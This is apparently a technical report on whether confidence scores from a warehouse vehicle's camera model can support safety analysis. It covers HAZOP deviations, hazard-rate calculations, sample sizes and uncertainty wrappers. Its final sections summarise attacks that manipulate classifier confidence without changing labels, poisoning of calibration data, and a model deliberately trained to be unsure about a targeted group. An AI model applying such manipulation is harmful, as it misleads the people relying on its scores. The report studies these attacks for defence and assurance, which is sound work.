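The danger of an intermittent score depends on the decision rule. On test data, the vehicle accepts 18% of occupied crossings as clear. Suppose it takes five images on its approach and keeps its speed if any of them gives "clear" with a score of at least 0.99. If the errors were independent and each image had an 18% chance of being wrongly accepted, the vehicle would keep its speed at 1 − 0.82⁵, or 63%, of occupied crossings. Successive images are similar, so the actual figure would probably be lower,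 though not below 18%. Requiring high scores on all five images would reduce the danger, but not by much if the model makes the same mistake on every image.

### The danger of underconfidence

"Less" makes the vehicle slow down more often, and needless braking can also cause accidents. Molloy and McDermid point out that a car whose emergency braking reacts to a nonexistent obstacle could cause a tail-end collision. They also describe a Tesla that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. Drivers behind such a car would not expect it to slow down. In the warehouse, a forklift truck could run into the back of the vehicle.

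Suppose a new camera divides all the logits by 1.5. A "clear" output now reaches the threshold of 0.99 only if its score would previously have been at least about 0.999. If 400 of every 1,000 crossings meet this condition, the vehicle slows down at 600 crossings instead of 100, or 12 times an hour instead of twice.

Workers who hear many false alarms may also start to ignore the vehicle's warnings. Suppose the vehicle sounds a horn whenever it slows down. On test data, a person is present at 8.2% of the 100 crossings where this happens. With the new camera, a person is present at no more than 10 of 600 such crossings, or less than 2%.

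The staff might instead respond to the underconfidence by lowering the acceptance threshold to about 0.955, which restores the old behaviour but can indirectly lead to more false clears. If someone later reinstalls the original camera without resetting the threshold, the vehicle will accept more crossings than it did before. With the numbers used earlier for a camera that raised the scores, it would accept 950 of 1,000 crossings and produce 3.1 false clears instead of 1.8.

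### The missing reference value

If the design temperature in a chemical plant is 80 °C, a single reading of 95 °C from a working thermometer shows a deviation of 15 degrees. But a confidence score of 0.998 has no such design value, so the team can't tell from the score alone whether it is too high.

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, note that judging an output's accuracy requires a reference. A classification of one input is either right or wrong, but a confidence score refers to a frequency over many inputs.

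The correct label is therefore a reference for the output but not for its score. Suppose all 900 accepted "clear" outputs have a confidence of 0.998, and 898.2 of them are right on average. If the reference is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, each right output scores 0.002 too low and each wrong one scores 0.998 too high. The total shortfall is 898.2 × 0.002, or about 1.8, and the total excess is 1.8 × 0.998, also about 1.8. These cancel, so the model is calibrated even though every score differs from its reference.

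The model's usual score is no better as a reference, because confidence should fall when accuracy does. If the lamps fail and the model becomes less accurate, an unusually low score may be correct, and the usual score would be overconfident.

The share of correct outputs in a group of crossings is a valid reference for the confidence score, but it depends on which group is chosen. In the earlier example, a score of 0.998 was correct for all accepted images together, but slightly too low for the bright ones and too high for the dim ones. A team that enters "more" in its worksheet therefore has to state which crossings it means.

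The vehicle also cannot detect overconfidence by itself. Molloy and McDermid explain that the part of a system that makes decisions has no other source to check its picture of the surroundings against. The warehouse vehicle has a separate laser scanner, which can show that a "clear" output was wrong. But even a calibrated model is wrong on 2 of every 1,000 outputs scored 0.998, so one such error does not prove that the score was too high.

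The team can avoid much of this difficulty by changing the parameter from the confidence score to the error rate among accepted outputs. The design intention could be that at most 0.2% of accepted "clear" outputs are wrong in this warehouse, under stated lighting and clothing conditions. The guide word "more" then means an error rate above 0.2%, which engineers can test by counting wrong outputs among those accepted.

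Even if the engineers find no errors, they need about 1,500 labelled accepted crossings to be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than 0.2%. The vehicle accepts 18 crossings an hour, so collecting them would take about 83 hours of driving. If the true rate were exactly 0.2%, the engineers would expect three errors in that sample, so they are likely to see none only if the true rate is much lower.

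### The limits of a HAZOP

A HAZOP works best for faults that engineers can identify in the design or the messages. The team can ask what the program does without a score, whether each score has a time stamp, and who changes the threshold after an update. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) says such analyses typically lead to derived safety requirements, additional requirements that control the failures found. For example, the vehicle could be required to reject any score without the approved version number, and engineers can then test whether the software does so.

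The team can identify plausible causes of "more", "less", "reverse" and "drift", such as new clothing or a dirty lens, and use them to decide which images to collect. It needs labelled data to find out whether each deviation is present and how large it is. For "perturbed", however, a sample of ordinary crossings gives little evidence of what an attacker could achieve.

The worksheet also doesn't show how likely a deviation is. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses HAZOP to identify hazards, then uses fault trees for the quantitative analysis. Chambers likewise adds frequencies in a separate worksheet on layers of protection. An analyst can therefore learn from an "overconfidence" entry that a fault tree needs a false-clear probability, but not what that probability is.

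The findings of a HAZOP also depend on the people who carry it out. Guiochet notes that no systematic method exists for adapting guidewords to a new field, and that the number of combinations can grow too fast to manage. For one task of a walking-aid robot, 9 conditions and 6 guidewords gave 54 possible deviations. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of guidewords is subjective, since experts may use different words for the same cause. For example, a score from the wrong model version could appear under "other than", "wrong" or "invalid". This does no harm if the team finds the problem at least once, but it means that the length of a worksheet is not evidence that it is complete.

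Molloy and McDermid consider the objection that competent designers would catch such obvious problems. They reply that malfunctions in cars already on the road show that designers do miss them. The argument supports using some systematic search but does not establish how many hazards their guidewords would find. They leave feedback from experience with the method to future work.

A search for deviations can easily miss some hazards. According to Qi and colleagues, HAZOP assumes that problems arise only when something departs from the design intention. But Smith and colleagues describe components whose accurate outputs are still dangerous. In one example, a car correctly measures its distance from lane markings that no longer apply, and may leave its lane as a result. McDermid and colleagues note that growing autonomy has led safety engineers to ask more explicitly whether a system is safe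 when it works as intended.

On test data, the warehouse vehicle's confidence score arrives on time, comes from the right model and is calibrated, so it meets the whole design intention. The vehicle still accepts 18% of occupied crossings as clear. Applying guidewords to the score would not reveal this, because the score does not deviate from the intention. The team would have to question the design intention or add the share of people missed as a separate parameter.

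## Can a residual hazard rate be derived from confidence?

The residual hazard rate is how often per operating hour a hazard still arises after the protective measures have acted. For the warehouse vehicle, the hazard is that it reaches an occupied crossing at full speed and the laser scanner fails to stop it. An analyst can calculate the rate from four factors:

residual hazard rate = crossings per hour × accepted share × accepted error rate × probability that the scanner fails

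The vehicle passes 20 crossings an hour and accepts 90% of them as clear. If 0.2% of the accepted outputs are wrong, it produces 20 × 0.90 × 0.002 = 0.036 false clears an hour, or one every 28 hours. The scanner fails on 1 demand in 100, which leaves 0.00036 unprotected false clears an hour, or one every 2,800 hours.

Only the accepted error rate comes from the model's confidence. It is 1 minus the mean confidence of 0.998, or 0.002, and this figure is correct only if the accepted "clear" outputs are calibrated. A more cautious analyst might use only the acceptance threshold of 0.99, which allows up to 1% errors if calibration holds. The result would then be five times as high, at 0.0018 an hour.

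The target determines whether either rate is acceptable. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) uses a limit of 10⁻⁷ an hour for driverless freight trains. The small warehouse vehicle's calculated rate is 3,600 times that limit, though its own target may be less demanding. Meeting the train limit with the same scanner would require that no more than about 1 in 1.8 million accepted outputs be wrong. A confidence score would have to be accurate to the seventh decimal place to support a claim that errors are that rare.

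### The number of labelled decisions

Engineers can avoid relying on calibration by counting errors. Suppose they label 1,500 accepted "clear" outputs and find 3 false clears. The observed error rate is 0.2%, but the true rate could be higher. The upper bound b at 95% confidence is the rate at which so few errors would have only a 5% chance:

P(at most 3 errors in 1,500 decisions, if the true rate is b) = 0.05

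This gives a b of about 0.52%. With that value, the residual hazard rate is 0.00093 an hour, 2.6 times the original result.

If there are no errors in n decisions, the equation becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05, and b is about 3/n. The table shows what this requires of the vehicle, which accepts 18 crossings an hour:

| Claimed accepted error rate | Decisions needed, all correct | Driving time | Residual hazard rate per hour |
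|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 83 hours | 0.00036 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,700 hours | 0.000018 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 167,000 hours, or 19 years | 0.00000018 |

Supporting a claimed error rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 decisions if none are wrong, and about 47,000 if one is. Even a claimed rate of 1 in a million would not meet the limit for freight trains. Gleirscher and colleagues reject plain random testing because small error probabilities require very large samples.

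Most of the labelled crossings are empty and can't produce a false clear, so engineers could save effort by having people stand at crossings. An accepted error rate of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to missing 0.9% of the people present, so about 330 occupied crossings without a miss would support the claim. The vehicle would encounter about as many occupied crossings among the 33,000 it would otherwise have to pass to accept 30,000. The current model misses 18% of the people present and would soon fail the test. The result holds only if the test subjects look and behave like real workers, and the engineers must also know how often people are present.

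*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) uses what engineers already know to reduce the number of tests. Its method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from a limited claim about the failure probability and assumes the worst case consistent with it. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure, before testing, that the accepted error rate is at most 1 in 100,000. In the worst case, the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 with probability 0.9 and just above 1 in 10,000 with probability 0.1. After about 8,300 correct decisions, they can be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000.

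This is much less than 30,000, but the reduction comes entirely from the initial 90% certainty. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior claims like this on evidence from development, such as formal verification of the network. For a camera model whose images may include unfamiliar clothing, 90% certainty of such a low error rate would be hard to justify.

### Video frames as evidence

Successive camera images show almost the same scene, so if the model recognises a person in one, it will probably do so in the next. Suppose the camera takes 150 images on each approach, and engineers label every image from 200 crossings and find no model errors. If the 30,000 images were independent trials, they would support a claim of 1 in 10,000. Counting each crossing as one trial supports a bound of only 1.5%.

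Even separate crossings may not be independent. If one worker in grey walks through the warehouse all morning, the model may make the same error many times, and engineers who test on a day when that worker is absent may see no errors. Recordings from many days and many people are therefore better evidence than the same number from one shift.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations assume independent demands and a constant failure probability. They report a belief among researchers that dependence between successive demands has a negligible effect when failures are absent or rare, but call for further study. That belief does not justify counting video frames as separate trials, because frames of the same crossing are far more alike than typical successive demands on a safety system.

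### A guarantee at a chosen threshold

So far, the engineers have fixed the threshold and measured the error rate. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017), the user instead chooses an acceptable error rate, and an algorithm finds a threshold that achieves it with high probability.

The algorithm sorts labelled examples by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. It counts the errors above that threshold and calculates an upper bound on the error rate with the equation used above. If the bound is below the target, it tries a lower threshold to accept more outputs. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. With m examples, the search takes about log₂(m) steps. Each step gets an equal share of the permitted failure probability, because trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one will appear to meet the target by chance.

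To obtain 1,500 accepted outputs for the vehicle, the engineers label about 1,670 crossings, so a search for the threshold takes 11 steps. If they used the same crossings to choose the threshold and measure the error rate, this correction would raise the upper bound for 3 errors from 0.52% to 0.74%. They can avoid the increase by using a separate set of crossings for each task.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy of 93.5%. They used about 5,000 images to set the thresholds and about 5,000 others to test them, and allowed a failure probability of 0.1%:

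| Target error rate | Share accepted in the test | Error rate in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, because they only need to rank outputs. Their guarantee holds even if the ranking is poor, but the system may then accept few outputs or miss the target. On ImageNet, the softmax score ranked outputs much better than a dropout method. When the system accepted 60% of images, the error rate was 10% with softmax and more than 20% with dropout.

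The guarantee has the same sampling limits as a simple count. With 5,000 examples and a failure probability of 0.1%, the method could not guarantee an error rate below about 0.2%, even if every output were correct. The guarantee also depends on the labelled examples coming from the same distribution as the operational data.

### A different mix of crossings

If people are present at 10% of crossings instead of 1%, the label-shift calculation given earlier puts the accepted share at 83.5% and the accepted error rate at about 2.2%. The vehicle then produces 0.36 false clears an hour, and the residual hazard rate rises tenfold to 0.0036.

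An analyst who relied on confidence would get the opposite impression, because the mean confidence of the accepted outputs is still about 0.998 but the vehicle accepts fewer crossings. The calculation gives 20 × 0.835 × 0.002 = 0.033 false clears an hour, slightly fewer than before the change.

One remedy is to measure the error rate separately for each kind of input and weight the results by how often each occurs. Software engineers call this distribution of inputs in use the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

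probability of error = Op_1 × λ_1 + … + Op_m × λ_m

Here Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the probability of an error in that cell. The earlier calculation with bright and dim images has the same form, with two large cells. When lamps fail, only the weights Op_i change.

Dong and colleagues use much smaller cells, in which all inputs should have the same correct label. They estimate each cell's weight from the density of the collected data, and its error probability by testing random inputs within the cell. Their simplest example has two-dimensional data in 62,500 cells. The average error probability rose from 0.30% when all cells counted equally to 0.49% when they were weighted by the operational profile, because errors were concentrated where inputs were common.

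The lower numbers are open to doubt. The classifier's measured test error was 1.8%, and if the test data follow the operational profile, the weighted estimate should be close to that. Dong and colleagues give an upper bound of 0.49%, barely above the estimate itself. Applying their formula to the variance they report gives about 0.9%, still only half the test error.

One possible cause is how they label cells that contain no collected data. They use a majority vote of the model's own outputs, so a cell where the model is always wrong counts as free of errors. They acknowledge that the method makes a strong assumption if the model performs very badly in some regions. In the warehouse, grey clothing could be such a region.

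The method also assumes that the collected data represent operational data, although developers often balance training data between classes on purpose. It assumes that the estimates for different cells are independent, which Dong and colleagues say is hard to justify. Images have too many possible cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress the images to a few dimensions and test only a sample of regions. Even without these steps, the formula is useful because it shows which quantities an engineer must remeasure when conditions change.

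### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper applies a similar idea to individual outputs. This separate component estimates how likely a model's output is to be wrong in the current situation. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) credits Kläs and Sembach (2019) with defining a dependable estimate as a justified upper bound on the probability of error at a stated confidence level.

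The wrapper separates three sources of uncertainty: how well the model fits its data, the quality of the input, and whether the system is being used within its intended scope. One part assesses input quality, often with a decision tree that groups situations, and another assesses scope. The wrapper then combines the two results.

For the vehicle, suppose the engineers have 10,000 labelled accepted images, sorted by the reading of a light sensor:

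| Lighting | Accepted images | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| Dim | 1,000 | 11 | 1.1% | 1.8% |

If the camera model gave a bright image and a dim image the same confidence of 0.998, the wrapper would report an error probability of up to 0.17% for the bright image and up to 1.8% for the dim one. With a limit of 1%, the vehicle would slow down in dim light however confident the camera model was. The bounds would still hold if dim images became more common, as long as the error rate within each group stayed the same.

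But these estimates are still averages over a group. The wrapper can't distinguish a worker in grey from an empty crossing under the same light unless the engineers have included a measurement that differs between the two. A decision tree also has hard boundaries, so a tiny change in a sensor reading can raise the estimate from 0.17% to 1.8%. Adding groups leaves fewer labelled images in each, which makes the bounds looser.

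The evidence for wrappers is promising but limited. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* reports that Jöckel and Kläs (2021) compared wrappers with ensembles and concluded that wrappers are particularly beneficial under difficult conditions, such as limited training data. To evaluate wrappers, *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) proposes splitting the calibration part of the Brier score into overconfidence and underconfidence, so an analyst can see how much of the error is overconfidence, the more dangerous kind.

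### Failures that coincide

The last factor in the calculation is the probability that the scanner fails. Multiplying by its ordinary failure rate of 1% is correct only if the scanner fails no more often during a false clear than at other times. The factor should be

P(the scanner fails | the camera model has produced a false clear)

If low sun through a loading door causes the camera model's false clears and also makes the scanner fail 1 time in 10, the residual hazard rate is 0.036 × 0.1 = 0.0036 an hour, ten times the original result. If people are also present at 10% of crossings, the rate rises to 0.036 an hour, or one unprotected false clear every 28 hours. Together, the two changes raise the rate a hundredfold, while the mean confidence stays at 0.998.

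A weaker connection also raises the rate. If glare accounts for only a fifth of the false clears, the scanner fails on 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 2.8% of them, which makes the rate almost three times the original. An ordinary test of the scanner might not reveal this, because if there is glare at 2% of all crossings, the scanner's overall failure rate rises only from 1% to about 1.2%.

Direct measurement takes a long time because it requires false clears, and the 1,500 accepted decisions contained only three. Even if the scanner would have stopped the vehicle all three times, its failure probability during a false clear could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Showing that it is at most 1% would take about 300 false clears without a scanner failure, or 8,300 hours of driving. Engineers can get evidence sooner by testing both sensors together in deliberately created glare, dust and other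 difficult conditions.

Zhao and colleagues describe the general problem as a "hard" demand that is likely to make both channels of a redundant system fail. They consider it an open challenge to derive the reliability each channel needs from the reliability required of the whole system.

### Obstacle detection on freight trains

The most detailed attempt in this literature to derive a hazard rate concerns freight trains that run without a driver or other staff. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) analyses the hazard that the system reports "no obstacle" when there is one, which is the train's equivalent of a false clear. Gleirscher and colleagues analyse the same hazard.

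Peleska and colleagues use redundant detection modules. Each module has two channels, for example a neural network and conventional image-processing software, and reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. Three such modules feed a voter, which accepts "no obstacle" only if all three agree. They conclude that this design can achieve a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour at speeds up to 120 km/h, even with cameras as the only sensors.

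The neural network itself can be quite unreliable. The calculation uses an error probability of 0.05 per processing cycle for it. This value is an estimate that railway experts considered plausible; Peleska and colleagues did not measure it. If six independent channels each miss 5% of obstacles, all six miss the same obstacle only once in 64 million cases.

This greatly reduces the testing each channel needs, since about 60 obstacle images without a miss are enough to support a 5% limit on its miss rate. But the result then depends almost entirely on the channels missing obstacles independently. If 1 obstacle in 10,000 is so hard to see that every channel misses it, the system fails at least once in 10,000 cases, which is over 6,000 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

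Peleska and colleagues therefore propose a test of independence. For each image, they identify the pixels that led each channel to its result, then use a chi-square test to check whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the engineers must retrain the network or change its design. Bad weather can still affect both cameras at once, but Peleska and colleagues expect at least one channel to recognise a degraded image and report a fault, which can stop the train.

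The test is a weak basis for multiplying the error probabilities. Two channels could recognise vehicles by different features, such as the wheels and the radiator grille, and still both miss a grey object lying on grey stones. Finding no relation also doesn't prove that there is none, especially for failures this rare. A more direct check would compare which obstacles each channel misses.

They also propose a way to look for network errors that ordinary testing might miss. They group images that the network treats alike into classes, then draw random images until every known class has appeared. This is known as the coupon collector's problem, and with 100 equally common classes it takes about 519 draws on average.

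The method also estimates the probability that an image belongs to an undiscovered class, and it counts every such image as a missed obstacle. This is cautious, but rare classes are still a problem. An unknown class that made up 1 in a million images would have a 5% chance of not appearing in 3 million random draws. A simple count requires the same sample size for an error rate of 1 in a million.

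### Chambers's layers of protection

Layer-of-protection analysis is a simpler way to combine safeguards. An analyst estimates how often a dangerous event starts, multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, and compares the result with a target. Chambers, whose HAZOP rows on confidence and drift appeared earlier, applies the method to the same factory vehicle:

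| | Navigation error after concept drift | Person enters the vehicle's path |
|---|---|---|
| Starting frequency | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Algorithmic safeguard: anomaly detection inside the vehicle | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Other safeguards | Remote override by an operator, 0.1; separate laser-based collision avoidance, 0.01; emergency stop button, 0.1 | Safety laser scanners, 0.01; separate laser-based collision avoidance, 0.01; fencing, 0.1 |
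| Result | 1 in a million a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| Target | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Result without the algorithmic safeguard | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |

For the navigation error, Chambers warns that the algorithmic safeguard could fail together with the main model if both learned from similar data, but the safeguard is still counted in the calculation as reducing the risk tenfold. Without that reduction, both results only just meet their targets, as the last row of the table shows.

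The remote override and the emergency stop button may also depend on each other, because both require an operator to notice the danger. If the same distracted person is responsible for both, they may amount to a single safeguard with a failure probability of 0.1. If the algorithmic safeguard also received no credit, the result for the navigation error would be ten times its target. Chambers himself concludes that analysts cannot assume protection layers are independent, since AI failures can spread across software boundaries.

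The starting frequency affects the result just as much. Chambers's vehicle works inside a manufacturing cell, where a person might rarely enter its path. The warehouse vehicle meets a person 0.2 times an hour, or 800 times in a year of 4,000 operating hours. Copying the worksheet's figure of 0.1 a year would underestimate this frequency by a factor of 8,000.

The accepted error rate of 0.2% already includes the effect of the acceptance threshold, because the vehicle has rejected the low-confidence outputs. Entering the threshold as an algorithmic safeguard and multiplying 0.036 false clears an hour by another 0.1 would count it twice. A separate anomaly detector could justify some credit, but only for the share of false clears it catches. To support a failure probability of 0.1, it would have to catch about 29 false clears in a row, which would take some 800 hours to collect.

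### Measured rates or individual scores

A measured accepted error rate is better than a confidence score for the hazard calculation. It is the quantity the calculation needs, it doesn't require calibration, and it comes with a bound that reflects the sample size. A mean confidence of 0.998 has no such bound. It implies an error rate of 0.2%, so if the true accepted error rate is 0.6%, a calculation based on the score is wrong by a factor of three, and the score alone can't be used to detect the error. The freight-train analysis and the cell-based method of Dong and colleagues also estimate error probabilities rather than take them from the network's confidence scores.

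Supporters of individual scores can reply that an average doesn't help much at a particular crossing. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, argue that a dependable uncertainty estimate for each result lets a user make an informed decision about what to do with that result. They demonstrate this with flow cytometry, a medical technique for analysing cells. A laboratory that knows only its average error rate can't tell which results to check again. The vehicle likewise needs a signal for when to slow down.

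Individual estimates can also respond to changes that make an old average wrong. If half of the accepted images become dim, the 0.2% error rate from last year's test is too low by a factor of three. A wrapper that distinguishes bright from dim images would report more uncertainty immediately, without new labels.

This is a good argument for using scores to control the vehicle and for measuring error rates under several conditions, but it does not justify putting raw softmax scores into the hazard calculation. The wrapper's estimates are useful there because they come from counted errors. Their main weakness, as with any such count, is that they give little information about conditions missing from the labelled data. The vehicle can slow down based on its confidence score, and the engineers can calculate the hazard rate from the upper bound on its accepted error rate and from tests of the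 camera and scanner together.

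## Can an attacker change the confidence and leave the answer unchanged?

In the HAZOP worksheet, the guideword "perturbed" covered deliberate changes to the camera image or the score. The best-known example is the adversarial attack, which changes the input, often too slightly to notice, so that the model gives a wrong output. An attack on confidence changes the score but not the output.

Suppose a person is standing at a crossing and the camera model wrongly outputs "clear" with a confidence of 0.95. The vehicle slows down, so the error does no harm. If an attacker raises the confidence to 0.995, the vehicle keeps its speed, although the model's output and accuracy are unchanged.

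Monitoring accuracy would not reveal the attack, even with a correct label for every image. The share of accepted crossings might not reveal it either. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 crossings are occupied and the model outputs "clear" at 4 of them, with 1.8 of these outputs scoring above the acceptance threshold and 2.2 below it. An attacker who raised those 2.2 scores above the threshold would increase the accepted false clears from 1.8 to 4, while the total number of accepted crossings would rise only from 900 to 902.2.

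The attacker can't do more without changing the model's outputs, because at the remaining 6 occupied crossings the model outputs "person", and only an ordinary adversarial attack could change that to "clear".

### Three aims

An attacker can make wrong outputs look certain, make right outputs look doubtful, or do both, so that the confidence scores no longer rank right outputs above wrong ones. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) classify the first aim as a threat to integrity, because the system acts on outputs it should reject. They classify the second as a threat to availability, because people stop using a system that always reports low confidence, such as a vehicle that slows down at every crossing.

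An attack that destroys the confidence ranking is especially harmful because changing the threshold cannot repair it. If wrong outputs have the highest scores, raising the threshold removes the right outputs first.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) gives the example of a lender that approves applicants only when its model predicts with high confidence that they will repay. An attacker could bankrupt the lender by making the model more confident that future defaulters will repay, without reducing the model's accuracy.

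### Damage to ranking

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked five image classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet images. They changed the images to lower confidence in correct labels and raise it in wrong ones, and rejected any change that altered the predicted label, so accuracy stayed the same. The attacker knows the whole network in their white-box tests, but in their black-box tests sees only the network's predicted labels and has to design the changes using other networks.

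They measured the damage by the error rate among accepted outputs, averaged over every share of outputs a system might accept. The table shows this average for one network, EfficientNet-B0, whose accuracy stayed at 77.7% throughout. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Largest change allowed per pixel value | In brightness levels (of 256) | Average accepted error rate, white-box | Average accepted error rate, black-box |
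|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 0.0005 | 0.13 | 29.2% | 7.9% |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 55.3% | 18.5% |
| 0.05 | 13 | Not reported | 30.1% |

Rounding to 256 brightness levels, as in an ordinary image file, would erase a change of 0.0005. A change of 0.005 is about one level, too small to see. With white-box changes of that size, almost all of the 20% most confident outputs were wrong. Only 22.3% of all outputs were wrong, so this is close to the worst possible result.

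They also attacked SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output that learns which inputs to accept. One version accepted 77.8% of CIFAR-10 images and was wrong on 0.67% of those. White-box changes of up to 0.005 raised that error rate to 8.29% with the same share of images accepted. The network was wrong on 6.46% of all images. If it had accepted all of these, the error rate among accepted images would have been 6.46/77.8, or 8.30%, so the attack had moved nearly every wrong output into the accepted group.

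Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that the attacker needs to know which outputs are right. This is a serious obstacle to attacking thousands of images, but someone watching a warehouse crossing can see whether a person is there. Altering the model's input is a greater obstacle. The experiments altered digital images, so an attacker would need either access to the link between the camera and the model or a physical pattern that had the same effect from different distances and in different light.

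### Damage to calibration

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) measured the effect on calibration in *Calibration Attacks*. They attacked a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer on three image datasets, including one of German traffic signs. The table shows the black-box results for the ResNet-50. The attacks did not change its accuracy, which was 88.1% on CIFAR-100 and 97.2% on the traffic signs.

| Attack | CIFAR-100, ECE | CIFAR-100, mean confidence | Signs, ECE | Signs, mean confidence |
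|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 91.6% | 1.9% | 98.0% |
| Lower every score | 54.0% | 46.5% | 39.6% | 59.1% |
| Raise every score | 12.4% | 99.6% | 2.9% | 99.8% |
| Lower right outputs, raise wrong ones | 60.6% | 50.2% | 41.9% | 59.7% |
| Set scores at random | 55.8% | 51.4% | 39.9% | 59.9% |

The attack in the fourth row has a theoretical maximum. With K classes, the confidence of a right output can fall to about 1/K before another class overtakes it, and the confidence of a wrong output can rise to 1. If the accuracy is q, the largest possible ECE is therefore

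q × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/K

On CIFAR-100, this is 99.1%. The actual attack reached only 60.6% because the researchers limited the number of attempts per image. It needed a median of about 42 queries to the model.

The third row matters most for the warehouse vehicle, and ECE is a poor warning sign in that case. On the traffic signs, ECE rose by only one percentage point, because a model that is right 97.2% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 2.8 points on average. But the mean confidence was 99.8%, so even the wrong outputs must have had a mean confidence above 90%.

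Raising confidence is harder than lowering it. On CIFAR-100 images with confidence near 90%, Obadinma and colleagues needed a median of 6 queries to lower the ResNet-50's confidence by about 10 points and 31 to raise it by as much. The softmax function explains at least part of the difference. With two classes, lowering confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 requires shrinking the gap between the logits by 0.8, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 requires widening the gap by 2.4.

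Detectors designed for ordinary adversarial attacks often miss attacks that change only the confidence. On CIFAR-100, one detector separated altered images from clean ones perfectly under the ordinary version of the black-box attack, with a ranking value of 1.00. The value fell to 0.71 when the attack only lowered confidence, and to 0.52, hardly better than chance, when it only raised confidence. The same detector still scored at least 0.94 against white-box attacks on the traffic signs.

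### Ensembles and dropout

Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resistant to attack than a single network, but Ledda and colleagues found them the least robust of the methods they tested.

Ledda and colleagues attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10 with changes of one to eight brightness levels, trying only to make the networks look more certain. They measured uncertainty partly by the variance in predictions across the members of an ensemble or across repeated runs with dropout. The strongest attacks reduced this variance to about 0.000001 for the ensemble and about 0.0001 for dropout.

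They also mixed 600 familiar images with 900 from CIFAR-100, which was not in the networks' training data. Without an attack, rejecting the most uncertain outputs removed mainly unfamiliar images. As the attack changed the unfamiliar images more, this method began to remove familiar images first.

The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with a single ResNet-50, and the ensembles' advantage almost disappeared under stronger attacks. With white-box changes of up to 0.0005, the average accepted error rate was 26.9% for the single network and 13.4% for an ensemble of ten. With changes of up to 0.005, the rates were 55.5% and 51.1%. An ensemble is therefore weak protection against an attacker who knows all its members.

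### Poisoned data

An attacker can also alter the training or calibration data before the model is deployed. Obadinma and colleagues describe an attack by Zeng and colleagues (2023) that creates a region of high confidence around a chosen unfamiliar input. In the warehouse, an attacker could use this to make the model confident about an unfamiliar object when its confidence should be low. Lorenz and colleagues (2023) studied attacks with the opposite aim, which poison data so that many inputs trigger a system's fallback and overload the people who handle them.

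Calibration sets are a particularly easy target because they are small. In the earlier temperature-scaling example, the model was right on 980 of 1,000 held-out images, and the fitted temperature of 1.59 gave every output a confidence of 0.98. Suppose an attacker relabels 15 of the 20 misclassified images to match the model's outputs. The model now seems to be right on 995 images, the fitted temperature falls to 1.17, and the confidence rises to 0.995. By changing 1.5% of the labels, the attacker has moved every output above the acceptance threshold of 0.99.

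Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because it sets its threshold from labelled data. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, divide the training data among several classifiers and the calibration data among several prediction sets, then combine the results. Each altered example then affects only part of the system, so the combined sets provably remain reliable under limited poisoning.

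### A dishonest model owner

The owner of a model may also want misleading scores. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away a certain group of applicants without openly refusing them. The lender trains its model to give these applicants low confidence scores, then uses the scores to justify sending them through a slow manual review.

A network can be trained to be less confident about chosen inputs with almost no change in overall accuracy. In one test, researchers trained a network that sorted CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad categories to be unsure about willows but not about other trees. For a willow, the training target was a probability of about 0.19 for "tree" and 0.04 for each other category, so the right category still came first. Overall accuracy was 83.98% before this training and 83.92% after. In the range of confidence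 scores where the willows now fell, confidence and accuracy differed by 58 percentage points.

The willows alone can't explain the rise in ECE from 6.6% to 18.2%. They made up 1% of the images, and changing the scores of 1% of a test set can change ECE by at most 2 percentage points. The rest of the rise must come from miscalibration elsewhere or from a different mix of test images. An auditor looking for a small mistreated group should therefore check each range of scores separately, as the paper's proposed audit does.

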